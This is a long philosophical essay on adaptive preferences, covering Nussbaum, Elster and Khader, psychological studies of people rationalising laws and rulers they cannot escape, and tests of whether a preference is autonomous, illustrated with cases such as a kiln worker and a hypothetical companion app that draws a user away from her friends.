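To test the factual claim, one has to separate being less dissatisfied from aspiring to less. Someone with a chronic illness may get used to it and report that she is satisfied with her life, but still aspire to be cured and accept a cure if one became available. Someone else may have lowered her aspirations, giving up all hope of recovery, and still be miserable. Burns (2016), in *‘Happy slaves’?*, notes that Sen thinks the distinction between happiness and contentment is important, which is another reason not to treat every favourable answer as the same state of mind.

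Even a study that follows the same people for decades can't show whether they have come to want less if it measures only how satisfied they are. Suppose a man rates his life 7 out of 10, then 4 when he becomes poor, then 7 again five years later, though he is no richer. He may feel as good as he used to, or he may now give a 7 to a life he would once have called a 4. In either case, he may still hope to escape poverty. To find out, researchers have to ask him what he is aiming for or see what he does when he has a chance to escape.

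Tania Burchardt's 2009 study, as Robeyns reports it in the LibreTexts chapter, comes closer to doing this. Burchardt used the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain that year. Among those who could state goals for themselves, aspirations varied with social and economic background. She also looked at sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to stay in full-time education, and found that past deprivation and inequality strongly influenced whether they did. Robeyns agrees with her that such a systematic pattern is an injustice.

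This is better evidence for the claim than the Calcutta survey, because it concerns what people aimed at and what they chose. But it doesn't show that those who left school wanted education less. Even if school is free, a family may need the wage a child could earn by leaving. Khader warns against "psychologizing structural constraints", that is, attributing to someone's attitudes what she does because of her circumstances. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* also distinguishes adapting one's means from adapting one's ends. A teenager who turns down university may have given up on learning and a good career, or he may hope to get both through an apprenticeship.

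David Clark reviewed the question for development studies in 2009 and concluded that the available evidence "only provides limited support for the adaptation argument". Robeyns still considers adaptive preferences a real phenomenon, and cites groups of women whom Khader describes. These positions are compatible, because there can be clear cases of adaptation even if it isn't the normal response to poverty. Observers who assume it is normal will see it in people who are simply short of money.

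### Reasonable choices among bad options

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks many of the standard cases involve no deformed preference. Suppose Jayamma ranks a fair wage above a low wage and a low wage above no wage. The kiln doesn't offer her a fair wage, so she takes the low one. She has the same ranking as anybody else and has chosen sensibly from the options available. If she doesn't protest, it may be because she expects to lose her job if she does. Vasanti, too, may have ranked a marriage without violence above the one she had, but for a long time seen no acceptable way to leave.

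This objection assumes that people's preferences include what they would choose if they had other options. Nussbaum describes an approach in economics, which she associates with Paul Samuelson, that treats preferences as nothing more than what people's actual choices reveal. On that view, we could say nothing about how Jayamma ranks a wage she has never been offered. Nussbaum rejects this approach, and anyone who makes Baber's objection must too, because the objection depends on what Jayamma would choose if the kiln did offer more. In this sense, Jayamma could have preferred a higher wage for thirty years without yearning for it or even thinking about it.

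If Baber is right, utilitarians can easily answer Nussbaum that Jayamma would be better off with a fair wage because she prefers it. They don't need a theory of capabilities to criticise the kiln. This seems correct about wages, since Jayamma is very unlikely to have turned down a rise. Vasanti's later life also fits Baber's objection. Nussbaum (2012) describes how she borrowed from her brothers to buy a sewing machine, disliked depending on them, and repaid them with a loan she got with help from the Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian organisation for poor working women. She evidently wanted independence once she could get it, but it is harder to say whether she had wanted it all along.

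The objection works less well for the women in Andhra Pradesh, who didn't know they were malnourished. Baber's defenders can say that these women always wanted to be healthy and were only mistaken about what health required. That is plausible, but if so, a researcher who had asked them to rank clean water against another good would have got an answer distorted by their situation.

Baber's account of preferences also doesn't try to capture Jayamma's beliefs about what she was entitled to. Nussbaum says that Jayamma lacked the sense that anyone was wronging her. A person can prefer more money without believing that her employer owes it, so Jayamma's preferences might have been ordinary even though her beliefs about entitlement had adapted to conditions at the kiln. Baber is probably right that Jayamma still preferred a fair wage, and Nussbaum is probably right that she didn't aspire to one.

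Baber's reading doesn't help anyone who wants to cite Jayamma's acquiescence in favour of the kiln. If she was making the best of bad options, taking the job shows that she preferred it to having no job, not that she approved of the people who set the wages. The kiln's owner would need evidence that she thought the arrangement fair, and that belief, if she had it, is the one most likely to have come from never having known any other arrangement.

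## Do people come to approve of rules and leaders they cannot escape?

Nobody can rerun Jayamma's life with a different employer to see whether her sense of what she was owed would change. Psychologists have run more modest tests on people who already have a view about a politician or a law. They change how likely or final the election result or the law seems, then check whether the person's view changes.

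They call a shift towards approval "rationalisation", a word they use more broadly than Elster did. For them it covers any process that makes something easier to accept, including the fox's dismissal of the grapes he couldn't reach as sour.

### Forecasts of an election

In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts the researchers had prepared, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. The forecasts were presented as the work of a panel of experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within one per cent. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be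 for them.

Republicans liked Bush more when the forecast put him ahead and less when it put him behind. They also liked Gore more as his chances improved, which the researchers call a "sweet lemon" effect. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell. They liked Bush slightly more as his chances rose, although that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with no party showed no clear change, though one would expect them to have changed most if participants had only been following the crowd. Kay and colleagues think that only people who care about an outcome have any discomfort to relieve.

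The forecast's effect was small compared with that of party loyalty. The published statistics imply that party explains about 42 per cent of the variation in ratings of Bush that the other factors don't explain. The equivalent figure for the forecast is about 4 per cent. A gloomy forecast made Democrats less enthusiastic about Gore, but it didn't make them switch sides.

An election forecast also reveals what other voters think, so Kay and colleagues ran another experiment without that complication. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. Each student read about either a rise or a cut, which was either very large or small. Students viewed a large change more favourably when it was more likely, whether it was a rise or a cut. The probability of a small change made no difference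 to them. The students still rated cuts well above rises, so although the strength of their preferences changed, those preferences would pass Elster's check that no ranking has reversed.

Most research on cognitive dissonance had looked at people justifying their own decisions, but the students hadn't chosen the fees. To explain why people would justify someone else's decision, Kay and colleagues drew on system justification theory, the theory that people want to see existing arrangements as fair and legitimate, even when those arrangements disadvantage them. Jost (2019) recounts in *A quarter century of system justification theory* that he and Mahzarin Banaji began in 1994 with the narrower question of why disadvantaged people sometimes share negative stereotypes of their own group.

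### Certain and nearly certain restrictions

Equally old research shows people doing the opposite. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm and his colleagues, people who learned that they couldn't choose a particular record as a gift rated it as much more desirable. Psychologists call this tendency to want something more because it is out of reach "reactance".

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that the difference depended on whether people saw the restriction as settled. They had 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read only this. Another also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students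 told the law was certain favoured lower limits more than the first group did, while those told it was probable favoured them less.

This is thin evidence, with about 25 students in each group. One of the two differences barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the other narrowly missed it. The pattern was clearer among students who drove often, where the two effects were about the same size but in opposite directions. Students who rarely drove showed neither effect.

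The students may have reasonably inferred that a law that had already passed was more likely to be good than one officials still had to vote on. To test this, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans how much being able to use a phone while driving mattered to them. Some had read about a planned ban in the United States and others about the same ban in India. Both versions contained the same clues about whether the ban was wise, but only the American ban would affect the participants.

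People who were sure a ban was coming at home cared less about using their phones than people who read that one was sure to come in India. Those who expected a ban at home cared more if officials might still reject it, whether the chance of rejection was "quite small" or "reasonable". Among people who read about India, the certainty of the ban made no significant difference.

Laurin explained the reasoning to the Association for Psychological Science in *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*. If people can't do anything about a restriction, they are better off giving up, but if they might overcome it, wanting the forbidden thing more will motivate them to fight. On this account, a person can fiercely oppose a proposed law and then accept it once it passes, without having learned anything else about it.

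This doesn't fit neatly with the earlier experiments. An 80 per cent chance of higher fees is not a certainty, so the Stanford students should have resisted it, but they minded it less than a 20 per cent chance. Kay and colleagues had no group that read nothing about the probability of a change, so all their students may have been resisting, and those who thought a rise unlikely may have been resisting hardest. But Laurin and colleagues found no such gradation. The students may instead have felt that they had no say in what the trustees did, so even a probable decision could feel settled, though neither paper tests this.

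People also have to notice that a policy restricts them before they will resist it. In *Response to restrictive policies* (2013), Laurin, Kay and colleagues found that participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, and even when something did, if they were mentally taxed. If that is right, a government that quietly reduced the council news in Ruth's feed would meet less resistance than one that announced a ban on it.

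### Attitudes on either side of a deadline

Reading about an imaginary law only weakly resembles living under a real one, so Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared people's attitudes in the days just before and after three real changes took effect.

The first was San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. Laurin recruited residents through Facebook advertisements. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more positive about it than those who answered on the Tuesday before. The two groups contained different people, so they might have differed to begin with.

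For her study of a smoking ban in Ontario, Laurin asked 248 smokers twice how much of their smoking they did in various places, including the parks and restaurant patios covered by the ban. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), smokers who answered again just before the ban gave much the same estimates, while those who answered again just after it lowered their estimates for the prohibited places. Laurin interprets this as smokers playing down how much the law affected them. But some may have been reluctant to admit to a habit that was now illegal, and a smoker who says the ban hardly affects him hasn't said that he approves of it.

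The strongest of the three studies concerned Donald Trump's first inauguration, and Laurin registered its design and analysis in advance. She surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016, in the week before the inauguration in January, and in the three days after it. They viewed his presidency more favourably once he took office, including those who had wanted another candidate and those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. The change didn't depend on whether they reported learning something new about him, and it seemed to follow from how real the presidency now felt to them.

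According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing*, participants were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes after the president's inauguration as before it. This figure counts people and doesn't measure how much their attitudes changed. Among those who viewed his presidency negatively, the improvement may have been slight.

These studies don't show that the effect lasts. Laurin's surveys ended within days of each change, and the earlier experiments measured attitudes within minutes of participants reading a page of text. A boost that faded within two weeks would explain little about attitudes to a government that had held power for thirty years. The effect would matter much more if it grew as people gave up more of their hopes.

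### Failed replications and stubborn losers

One of system justification theory's boldest claims was that disadvantaged people defend the system more than anyone else, because they have the most discomfort to relieve. Jost and three colleagues reported evidence for this in *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*. But when Mark Brandt tested the claim in 2013 on large surveys from the United States and other countries, the average effect was usually close to zero or in the opposite direction. So we can't assume that the poorest people under a government will support it most.

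Other experiments have tried to make people defend their society by making them feel that it is under threat. Kay and colleagues reported in *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* (2005) that such a threat changed how people judged those who do badly in that society. *A Replication of System‐Threat Paradigm in Japan* (Kakimoto, Tsukamura and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that found none of the predicted effects. *Examining the impact of system threat on evaluation of the poor* describes two more experiments with null results. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (Jylhä, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a replication with 567 participants, only partly reproduced the results of another study based on the theory.

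These failures were in related experiments, not the ones about elections, speed limits and smoking. They still lower confidence in those findings, because some of the same researchers used similar methods and explained their results by the same motive. Laurin's inauguration study deserves more weight than the study of 76 students because it had a larger sample and a preregistered analysis.

A much bigger replication failure concerns cognitive dissonance. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails what to conclude and not to conclude*, discusses a project in which 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write essays, some of them against their own opinions. People given a strong sense of choice about writing against their opinions should have changed those opinions more than people who were not, but the project did not find this. That is a serious problem for the idea that people adjust their attitudes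 to justify what they have freely done, but less of a problem here, since nobody chooses to be subject to a smoking ban.

Some people also don't come round. In the surveys used in *Donald Trump and the Lie*, which ran from the 2020 election until a week after Joe Biden's inauguration, about half of Republicans did not accept that the result was legitimate or that Biden had won. Laurin and colleagues had already suggested that whether people see a restriction as final may matter more than whether it really is. They could reply that these voters didn't regard the result as settled. But unless someone measures what people believe beforehand, this reply can explain any outcome, since one can always say that those who approved felt stuck and those who objected didn't.

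*How do you like me now*, a master's thesis by Abel, compares American elections and finds that people who voted for the loser usually feel warmer towards the winner afterwards, but not when the winner received fewer votes than the runner-up. Such a president is just as inescapable as any other, so these voters seem to have cared about whether he had won fairly, as well as whether the result was final. The evidence is limited, because only two elections in the past hundred years, those of 2000 and 2016, have had this result. Laurin did find people warming to Trump after the 2016 election, though she studied the days around his inauguration rather than the vote.

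### What a rise in approval can hide

Kay and colleagues suggest that even autocracies probably benefit from this kind of rationalisation. Laurin and colleagues, writing during the Arab uprisings, proposed that citizens may rationalise what a regime does for as long as it seems permanent, and turn against it when they see similar regimes fall. Both are extrapolations from experiments on Americans and, in Laurin's case, Canadians, who can vote out a government and repeal a speed limit. A law that is "certain" in this sense is far less final than a dictatorship, so people under a dictatorship might rationalise more. But Laurin and colleagues think that some restrictions are too abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, such as a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages.

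Suppose that Ruth's government proposes to abolish her town council. Of every 100 residents, 40 would favour the idea if they considered it without thinking about whether it would happen. While the vote is pending, some residents resist the idea, and only 30 tell a pollster that they favour it. Once the council has gone for good, the number rises to 50. The government can truthfully announce that support has risen by 20 points since the reform, but 10 of those points come from the end of people's resistance, 10 come from rationalisation, and none come from anything the government has done well.

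In this example, 30 is no more accurate than 50. If reactance inflates opposition while a measure is still in doubt, the measure's critics can't treat the earlier poll as the residents' real opinion either. Laurin similarly advises policymakers that polls taken before a change overestimate how much opposition there will be afterwards. A government can make use of this by presenting its decisions as final, without persuading anyone that they are good.

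These experiments weaken Elster's reply to Lukes, since a sentence about whether a law was certain to pass was enough to shift people's attitudes towards it. The shift is small, and it can't explain why nearly everyone in a country would support its ruler. But when approval rises after a ruler has abolished elections or closed the borders, it does give a reason to ask how much of the rise would remain if people thought they could still get rid of him.

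## Can the way a preference was formed show whether it is autonomous?

Some philosophers propose process tests, which judge whether a preference is a person's own by how it arose or what sustains it, not by what it is for. They think a person's reaction to learning what influenced her preference can help reveal whether it is her own. For example, the students who became more favorable to lower speed limits when they read that the law was certain would probably have given safety as their reason, not the law's certainty. If the researchers had told one of them what had influenced her, she might have dropped her view, or she might have decided that the limits were a good idea anyway.

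### Three tests

Elster lacked a definition of autonomy. Colburn defines it as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and he argues that covert influence prevents people from deciding for themselves. An influence is covert if it can explain someone's preference only as long as she doesn't know about it.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People in the audience come to want ice cream and suppose they want it because it is nice. None of them could think "I want this only because of the adverts" and still want it in the same sincere way. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he realises he believes it only because he can't reach them.

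An influence can be unconscious without being covert. People seldom think about what made them hungry, but the explanation would still hold if they did. Colburn also doesn't claim that a covertly produced desire must disappear when the person finds out what caused it. She may still want the ice cream, but either she now has other reasons for wanting it, or the desire has become a craving she would rather not have.

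Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, argues that a person is autonomous in having a preference if she would not feel deeply alienated from it on learning how it was formed. Someone who is alienated from a desire dislikes having it, feels it as an outside force, and wants to be rid of it. Christman imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary politics only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, an experience she has suppressed. If she would disown her politics on learning this, she is not autonomous in them now.

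Christman used to focus on how a desire formed. Mele quotes his original version in *History and Personal Autonomy*, in which a desire was autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Christman now thinks someone can believe his upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave him.

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) defends an endorsement test he first proposed in 2009. As Breakey quotes it, an adaptive preference is rational if the person "would endorse it upon reflection". This is strictly a test of rationality, but Breakey also uses it as an account of autonomy. Bruckner cares less about how someone acquired a preference than about whether she could autonomously keep it, though he says she must reflect on how it formed as well as on what it is for.

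### Four cases

A monk used to enjoy wine, company and fine clothes. He decided he would be freer if he didn't want them, and spent ten years training himself not to.

An athlete ruined her knee at twenty-four and took up coaching because she could no longer compete. By thirty, she preferred coaching to competing.

A woman grew up in a village where no girl went to school. She has never wanted to go, and she says that school isn't for people like her.

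Ruth has lost her wish to see her friends and now prefers the companion app. She hasn't noticed what changed her.

| | Colburn: no covert influence | Christman: no alienation | Bruckner: endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Athlete | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Woman raised to expect no schooling | Passes if she can accept her upbringing as the explanation | Unclear, because her upbringing may have prevented fair reflection | Probably passes |
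| Ruth | Depends on how the companion changed her | Passes unless she would recoil from the preference | Passes only if she would approve of the preference |

The monk knows how he came to want so little, and he approves of it. Colburn thinks that such a man could even have used covert means. If his own efforts to change had failed, he might have gone to an expert who changes people's preferences without their noticing, and he would still have made the important decision openly.

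The athlete passes because she can acknowledge that she took up coaching only because of her knee and still prefer it just as much. She may wish the injury had never happened, but she doesn't wish to be rid of her love of coaching. Christman's original version might have given the wrong result here, since she would surely have resisted a process that began with a ruined knee. She would be like the fox if she had decided that competing was childish only because she could no longer do it.

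Under Colburn's test, the result for the woman depends on what she believes. If she says that girls in her village don't go to school and she keeps to the village's customs, she already knows the explanation and accepts it. If she says that schooling is useless to women, but believes this only because nobody offered her any, the influence is covert. Under Christman's test, the result depends on whether she could reflect fairly. He doesn't count reflection by someone whose education severely limited her chances to ask questions. So her calm on hearing her own history may prove nothing, and nobody knows how she would have reacted after a freer upbringing. Bruckner's test, as Breakey quotes it, has no such exception, so she passes if she endorses her preference.

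To apply Colburn's test to Ruth, we need to know how the companion changed her. If she came to prefer it simply because it is less trouble than her friends, she could know this and go on preferring it. But suppose it often remarked that her friends had let her down, and the provider had designed these remarks to keep her using it. If the remarks worked only because she took them for sincere concern, the influence was covert. Ruth would have trouble finding this out, although the provider's staff might know.

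The other two tests can disagree about Ruth. Suppose someone shows her a record of her phone calls, which dwindle from the month she got the companion, and she shrugs. She passes Christman's test because she doesn't feel alienated, but she fails Bruckner's because she hasn't endorsed anything. She might pass Christman's even if she were a little ashamed. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) points out that Christman wavers between ruling out all alienation and ruling out only deep alienation. Quante thinks that ruling out all of it would be too strict, since most of us have mixed feelings about some of our traits, and that ruling out only the deep kind would be too lenient.

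### When people know the cause and keep the preference

Bruckner argues that Colburn has not shown that a covert origin alone makes a preference defective. What first caused a preference may differ from what sustains it, and the person who has it may justify it by some other reason. Suppose a woman in the cinema learns about the adverts, remembers that she likes ice cream and that it is a hot evening, and buys one. Her preference had a covert origin, but it is hard to see what is wrong with it now.

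Colburn can reply that the adverts no longer explain her preference, so she has become autonomous. This seems right, but it means that her autonomy depends largely on how she reacted to the news. If she had been disgusted and still craved the ice cream, knowing about the adverts would not have made her autonomous. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn would accept a further condition, that a covert influence is a problem only if the person would repudiate the preference on learning of the influence. That would bring Colburn's test close to Christman's.

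A covert cause can also produce a preference that is good for the person. Suppose a father forbids his son to touch the novels on the top shelf, hoping the boy will read them in secret. The trick works only because the boy doesn't see through it. At forty, he loves novels and can explain why. It makes more sense to judge his preference by what sustains it now, which is the novels themselves, than by its origin. If we judged it by its origin, we would have to say his love of reading is not his own.

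This is also a problem for a stronger claim in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015). Colburn calls a preference authentic if satisfying it contributes to the person's life going well, and he argues that a preference is authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation. If the father's trick still counted as the explanation of the man's wish to read, Colburn's claim would imply that the man gains nothing from satisfying that wish. To avoid this, Colburn needs "explanation" to mean whatever explains the preference today.

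The same distinction applies to approval of a government. A citizen may first have come to trust the government because of a propaganda film she saw at six, but trust it now because she has watched it settle disputes fairly for thirty years. The film doesn't undermine her present approval, but continued propaganda would if her approval depended on it.

Breakey doubts that autonomy settles whether we should respect a preference. In his example, Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She has escaped their control and still loves the game. Being forbidden to play would be a real loss to her, however her love of it began. Taking away Ruth's companion might likewise be cruel, even if the provider covertly made her fond of it. But we can let her keep the companion without counting her fondness in the provider's favour.

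An open manipulator can also pass Colburn's test easily. The provider could announce that most users gradually lose interest in their friends. If users who had read and understood the announcement still lost interest, the influence would not be covert. In 2011 Colburn left open whether freedom from covert influence was enough for independence, so he could still look for another reason why these users lack it, but his 2015 claim leaves less room for one.

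### Reflection with adapted standards

Christman and Bruckner both rely on the person's own reflection, so their results depend on the standards she brings to it. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who has grown up believing that she ought to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If her judgment about her wants always had authority over them, she would become more autonomous by losing her reluctance. Friedman thinks the wife may be more autonomous if she acts on the reluctance and questions her ideal of obedience.

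Colburn adds that this ideal could itself have come from adaptation, if her society had little to offer an independent woman. His test has an advantage over Bruckner's here, because he can apply it to her values as well as her preferences. Reflection might lead people to object if a ruler had shaped only what they wanted, but it might make them ashamed of their doubts if the ruler had also shaped their idea of a good citizen.

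People also misjudge themselves when no ruler has influenced them. Christman's example is the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who is married but in love with his cousin Sue. Jude reflects on his feelings for her in the light of his strict Christian upbringing and decides that they are only friendly concern. His jealousy is a better guide to what he wants than his considered judgment. Christman also cites psychological research in which people regularly mistake the causes of their own behaviour.

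Christman nevertheless thinks that citizens should speak for themselves in politics. He holds that political institutions are legitimate only if autonomous citizens can endorse them, and that nobody else can do this on a citizen's behalf. A citizen's right to speak therefore doesn't depend on her being the best judge of her own motives. This is a good reason not to let an expert overrule Ruth's vote, but it doesn't make her approval better evidence that the government serves her interests. Christman accepts that accurate self-knowledge would matter more if the state existed mainly to satisfy interests that people already had, as in the tradition that goes back to Thomas Hobbes.

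All three tests also depend to some extent on what a person would think or feel in a situation she may never be in. A reviewer of Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that someone who had never reflected on how to live could count as fully autonomous. Other people could also decide on her behalf that she would not feel alienated. A government could then claim that its subjects would approve of their upbringing if they thought about it, while making sure that they never did. The reviewer concludes that autonomy requires at least some actual reflection.

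We can't demand actual reflection for every preference. Colburn describes a talented geneticist and pianist who chooses cancer research without explicitly weighing it against music. She could explain her choice if someone asked, and it would be odd to say it wasn't hers. Reflection can also do harm. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Even if she has decided to stay, her partner may be shaken. But it is reasonable to demand some actual reflection when a government cites people's approval as a reason it should rule.

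### The regress problem

Suppose Ruth does reflect, and she endorses her preference because she thinks good company should ask nothing of her. She didn't think so at twenty-five, when she sat through her friends' complaints. If she learned this standard from years with an undemanding companion, she is using one effect of the companion to approve of another. So we also need to check how she came to hold the standard. She might defend it by saying that a good life is a calm one, but then we would need to check where that idea came from as well.

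If we keep asking where each standard came from, we may never finish. If we return to a standard that Ruth has already used, her standards only support one another. If we stop at one she has never examined, it is unclear why she had to examine her original preference. People with good upbringings face the same problem, because a child has no standards with which to choose her first ones. If autonomy required a person to approve every standard using another that she had formed independently, nobody would be autonomous, including the monk.

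One reply is to shift the burden of proof. Quante proposes that accounts of autonomy should have a "default-and-challenge" structure, in which we take people to be autonomous unless there is a particular reason to doubt it. We then don't have to trace the geneticist's values back to her childhood, but we do need to know what counts as a good reason for doubt.

Christman looks at the conditions under which someone reflects, and requires that nothing distort her reflection in a way that guarantees a particular result. His examples of distortion include drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that stops her from considering other ideas, and an education that severely limits her chances to question things. This helps with the regress because we can find out whether someone was drugged or frightened without asking her to approve of another standard.

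It is harder to say which kinds of upbringing are unfair. Every upbringing makes some questions easier to ask than others, and Christman admits that the condition needs refining because everyone's reflection is distorted to some extent. The word "guarantee" also makes the condition permit too much influence. If the provider arranged things so that 95 users in 100 would approve of the companion on reflection, it would not have guaranteed any user's approval, but we would still have reason to distrust the result.

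A later definition, which Quante quotes from Christman's 2009 book, suggests a way to look for such influence. The person must be able to reflect at length and "over a variety of conditions" without feeling alienated. Ruth might consider her evenings at home, with the companion switched on, and again after a month at her sister's house. If she approved of them only at home, the setting would partly explain her approval. If she approved in both places, we would have less reason to think the companion was producing her approval.

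### The ability to revise and contact with alternatives

Fair reflection isn't enough for autonomy if a person can't act on it. Christman mentions an unwilling addict who sees what is wrong with his life but can't resist his cravings. He therefore requires that a person be able to change any trait from which she feels alienated. Ruth would fail this condition if she were dismayed at losing her friendships but couldn't make herself want to see her friends again.

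The ability to revise also makes the regress less worrying. People don't choose their first standards, but they can use some of them to criticise the others. A girl whose parents taught her both obedience and fairness may notice that her brothers don't have to obey anyone. She didn't choose to value fairness, but she can use it to revise what she thinks about obedience.

Christman doesn't require people to be able to give up all their commitments because, as the review explains, he thinks some define people so completely that this would be unrealistic. A mother, for example, need not be able to stop loving her children. This seems right, but it creates a gap in his condition. Someone whose standards have adapted completely never feels alienated, so it never matters whether she could change. The woman who expects no schooling might be unable to want it and still satisfy the condition.

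A stricter condition would require that Ruth could revise her preference if she saw good reasons to. Elster makes a similar point when he says that adaptation is less worrying if people know they are free to do otherwise, but this condition concerns their freedom to want something else. The best evidence of whether Ruth could come to want her friends' company again would be what happened when similar users tried. A programmer building a formal version of reflective endorsement into an AI system would face the same question.

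People also need contact with alternatives, because they can't reconsider a way of life using only what that way of life has taught them. Breakey quotes the Stoic philosopher Epictetus on girls who see that men value them only for giving pleasure, and so put all their hopes in adorning themselves. Breakey suggests that the girls may not know about other ways to be happy, or how short-lived this one will be. He expects people to endorse adaptation on reflection when it rests on accurate information, but not when it rests on mistakes like these.

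Ruth has an advantage over the woman from the village because she once had close friends and can compare the two ways of spending an evening. But her memory of them may have faded, and the feed may mostly show her people who quarrel with their friends. A provider that chooses which alternatives people see can show them plenty and still steer their judgment.

Contact can itself change what people want. After a month with her old friends, Ruth might prefer them simply because she had got used to them again, as Elster's farm worker gets used to the city. We can't assume that the latest preference is the autonomous one. It would help to know whether she could give reasons for the change, and whether they still convinced her once she was back home.

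The woman's preference also can't determine what other women should have. Breakey thinks an adaptive preference can give someone a good reason to consent or refuse on her own behalf, but not to allocate opportunities to others. So her lack of interest in school is no reason for the village to keep her daughter out. Now suppose the woman herself visits a school, talks freely with women who went to one, and has a real chance to enrol. If she still says it isn't for her, and would say so in many different settings, a process test gives us no further reason to object to her preference. Anyone who thinks she is missing something would have to argue that schooling is valuable whether she wants it or not.

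## Must a test also judge what people have come to want?

A process test gives us no reason to object to the preference of the woman who visited a school, had a real chance to enrol and still said it wasn't for her. Some philosophers think we may need to object anyway. They propose content tests, which judge a preference by what it is for, usually against an account of a good life.

Nussbaum argues for a content test using educational videos that the Self-Employed Women's Association, the group that helped Vasanti with a loan, made to show women more of their options. She concludes that when we say the videos improved the women's preferences, we are relying on a view about what is valuable, not just on the fact that the videos informed them. As Begon (2015) explains in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Nussbaum asks whether we would say the same of videos that taught women to hide in the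 house all day, or to believe that they were "made for physical abuse". Those videos would change women's preferences too, but nobody would call the change progress.

A defender of process tests can answer part of this. Teaching women to hide in the house cuts them off from alternatives, which is a fault in the process whatever one thinks of staying at home. But calling "you were made for abuse" a mistake requires a view about how people ought to be treated, which calling "this water is clean" a mistake does not.

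Nussbaum also thinks process tests can flag harmless adjustments, such as when the children in her example get over their wish to fly. She says Elster needs "a substantive theory of justice and central goods" to separate such cases from harmful ones.

### Nussbaum's list as a test

Her own theory of central goods is a list of ten capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and mind, emotional attachment, practical reason (planning one's own life), affiliation with other people, living with other species, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings.

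Used as a test, Nussbaum's list counts some habitual preferences and disregards others. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, quotes Nussbaum as writing that a habitual preference not to have something on the list "will not count in the social choice function", the procedure that turns people's preferences into policy. An equally habitual preference to have it will count. Suppose that 70 women in a village have never wanted the vote, 30 have always assumed they should have it, and neither group has thought about the matter. A government that followed Nussbaum would disregard the preference of the 70 and give all 100 the vote.

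Nussbaum's list concerns opportunities, which people don't have to use. A religious woman who fasts can pass the test, since she may value being well fed and still go hungry for her faith. A monk who gave up wine and company passes for the same reason if he sees the value of what he gave up. Begon gives the harder case of an asexual person who thinks the opportunity for sexual satisfaction is unimportant and that life is complete without it. Nussbaum must either take that opportunity off the list or treat this person's opinion as unreliable.

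The list may even cover Ruth's loss of her friends, although she could still ring them. Nussbaum thinks that a capability requires internal readiness as well as outside conditions, so owning books doesn't give an illiterate person the capability to read. She also recommends checking for "emotional barriers" before crediting people with a capability they never use. If years with an undemanding companion have left Ruth unable to sit through a friend's complaint, she has lost part of the capability for friendship.

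Terlazzo identifies a problem here. For many items on the list, being ready to use a capability seems to include valuing it. A man raised to think only of himself, for example, isn't able to care for other people merely because they live next door. But if a person lacks a capability until she values it, she can never turn it down as worthless, because her refusal would show that she wasn't yet free to refuse.

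Nussbaum's way of drawing up the list may have a similar fault. She hopes that people from many cultures will agree on the list after reflection. Begon points out that if only reliable preferences count, and a preference is reliable only if it favours what is on the list, then the agreement includes only people who already agreed with it.

### Khader's three conditions

Serene Khader also judges preferences by whether they let people live well, but she uses a deliberately vague and minimal idea of what that takes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, her 2011 book, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

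1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. We believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

Khader avoids saying that bad conditions *cause* the preference, which makes her definition looser than the usual one. She doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

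One of her cases is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband, at the risk of catching HIV, because she is afraid of angering him. An aid worker can't say whether her preference is bad for her until he knows what would happen if she refused. He might think that the first condition obviously holds, since the infection could ruin her health. But she might tell him that her husband would beat her or stop supporting her. In that case, she is accepting one danger to keep her income and physical safety, which are also part of basic flourishing.

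The second condition is easier to judge, because a woman who depends on a man she fears is not living in conditions that favour flourishing. For the third, he needs to know what she would do if she had her own wage and somewhere safe to go. If she would insist on condoms the next day, he should help her get the wage and the safe place and leave her preferences alone. If she thinks a wife may never refuse her husband, whatever she earns, then he has a reason to discuss that belief with her. He can't tell which is true by watching her, because she would behave the same way in either case.

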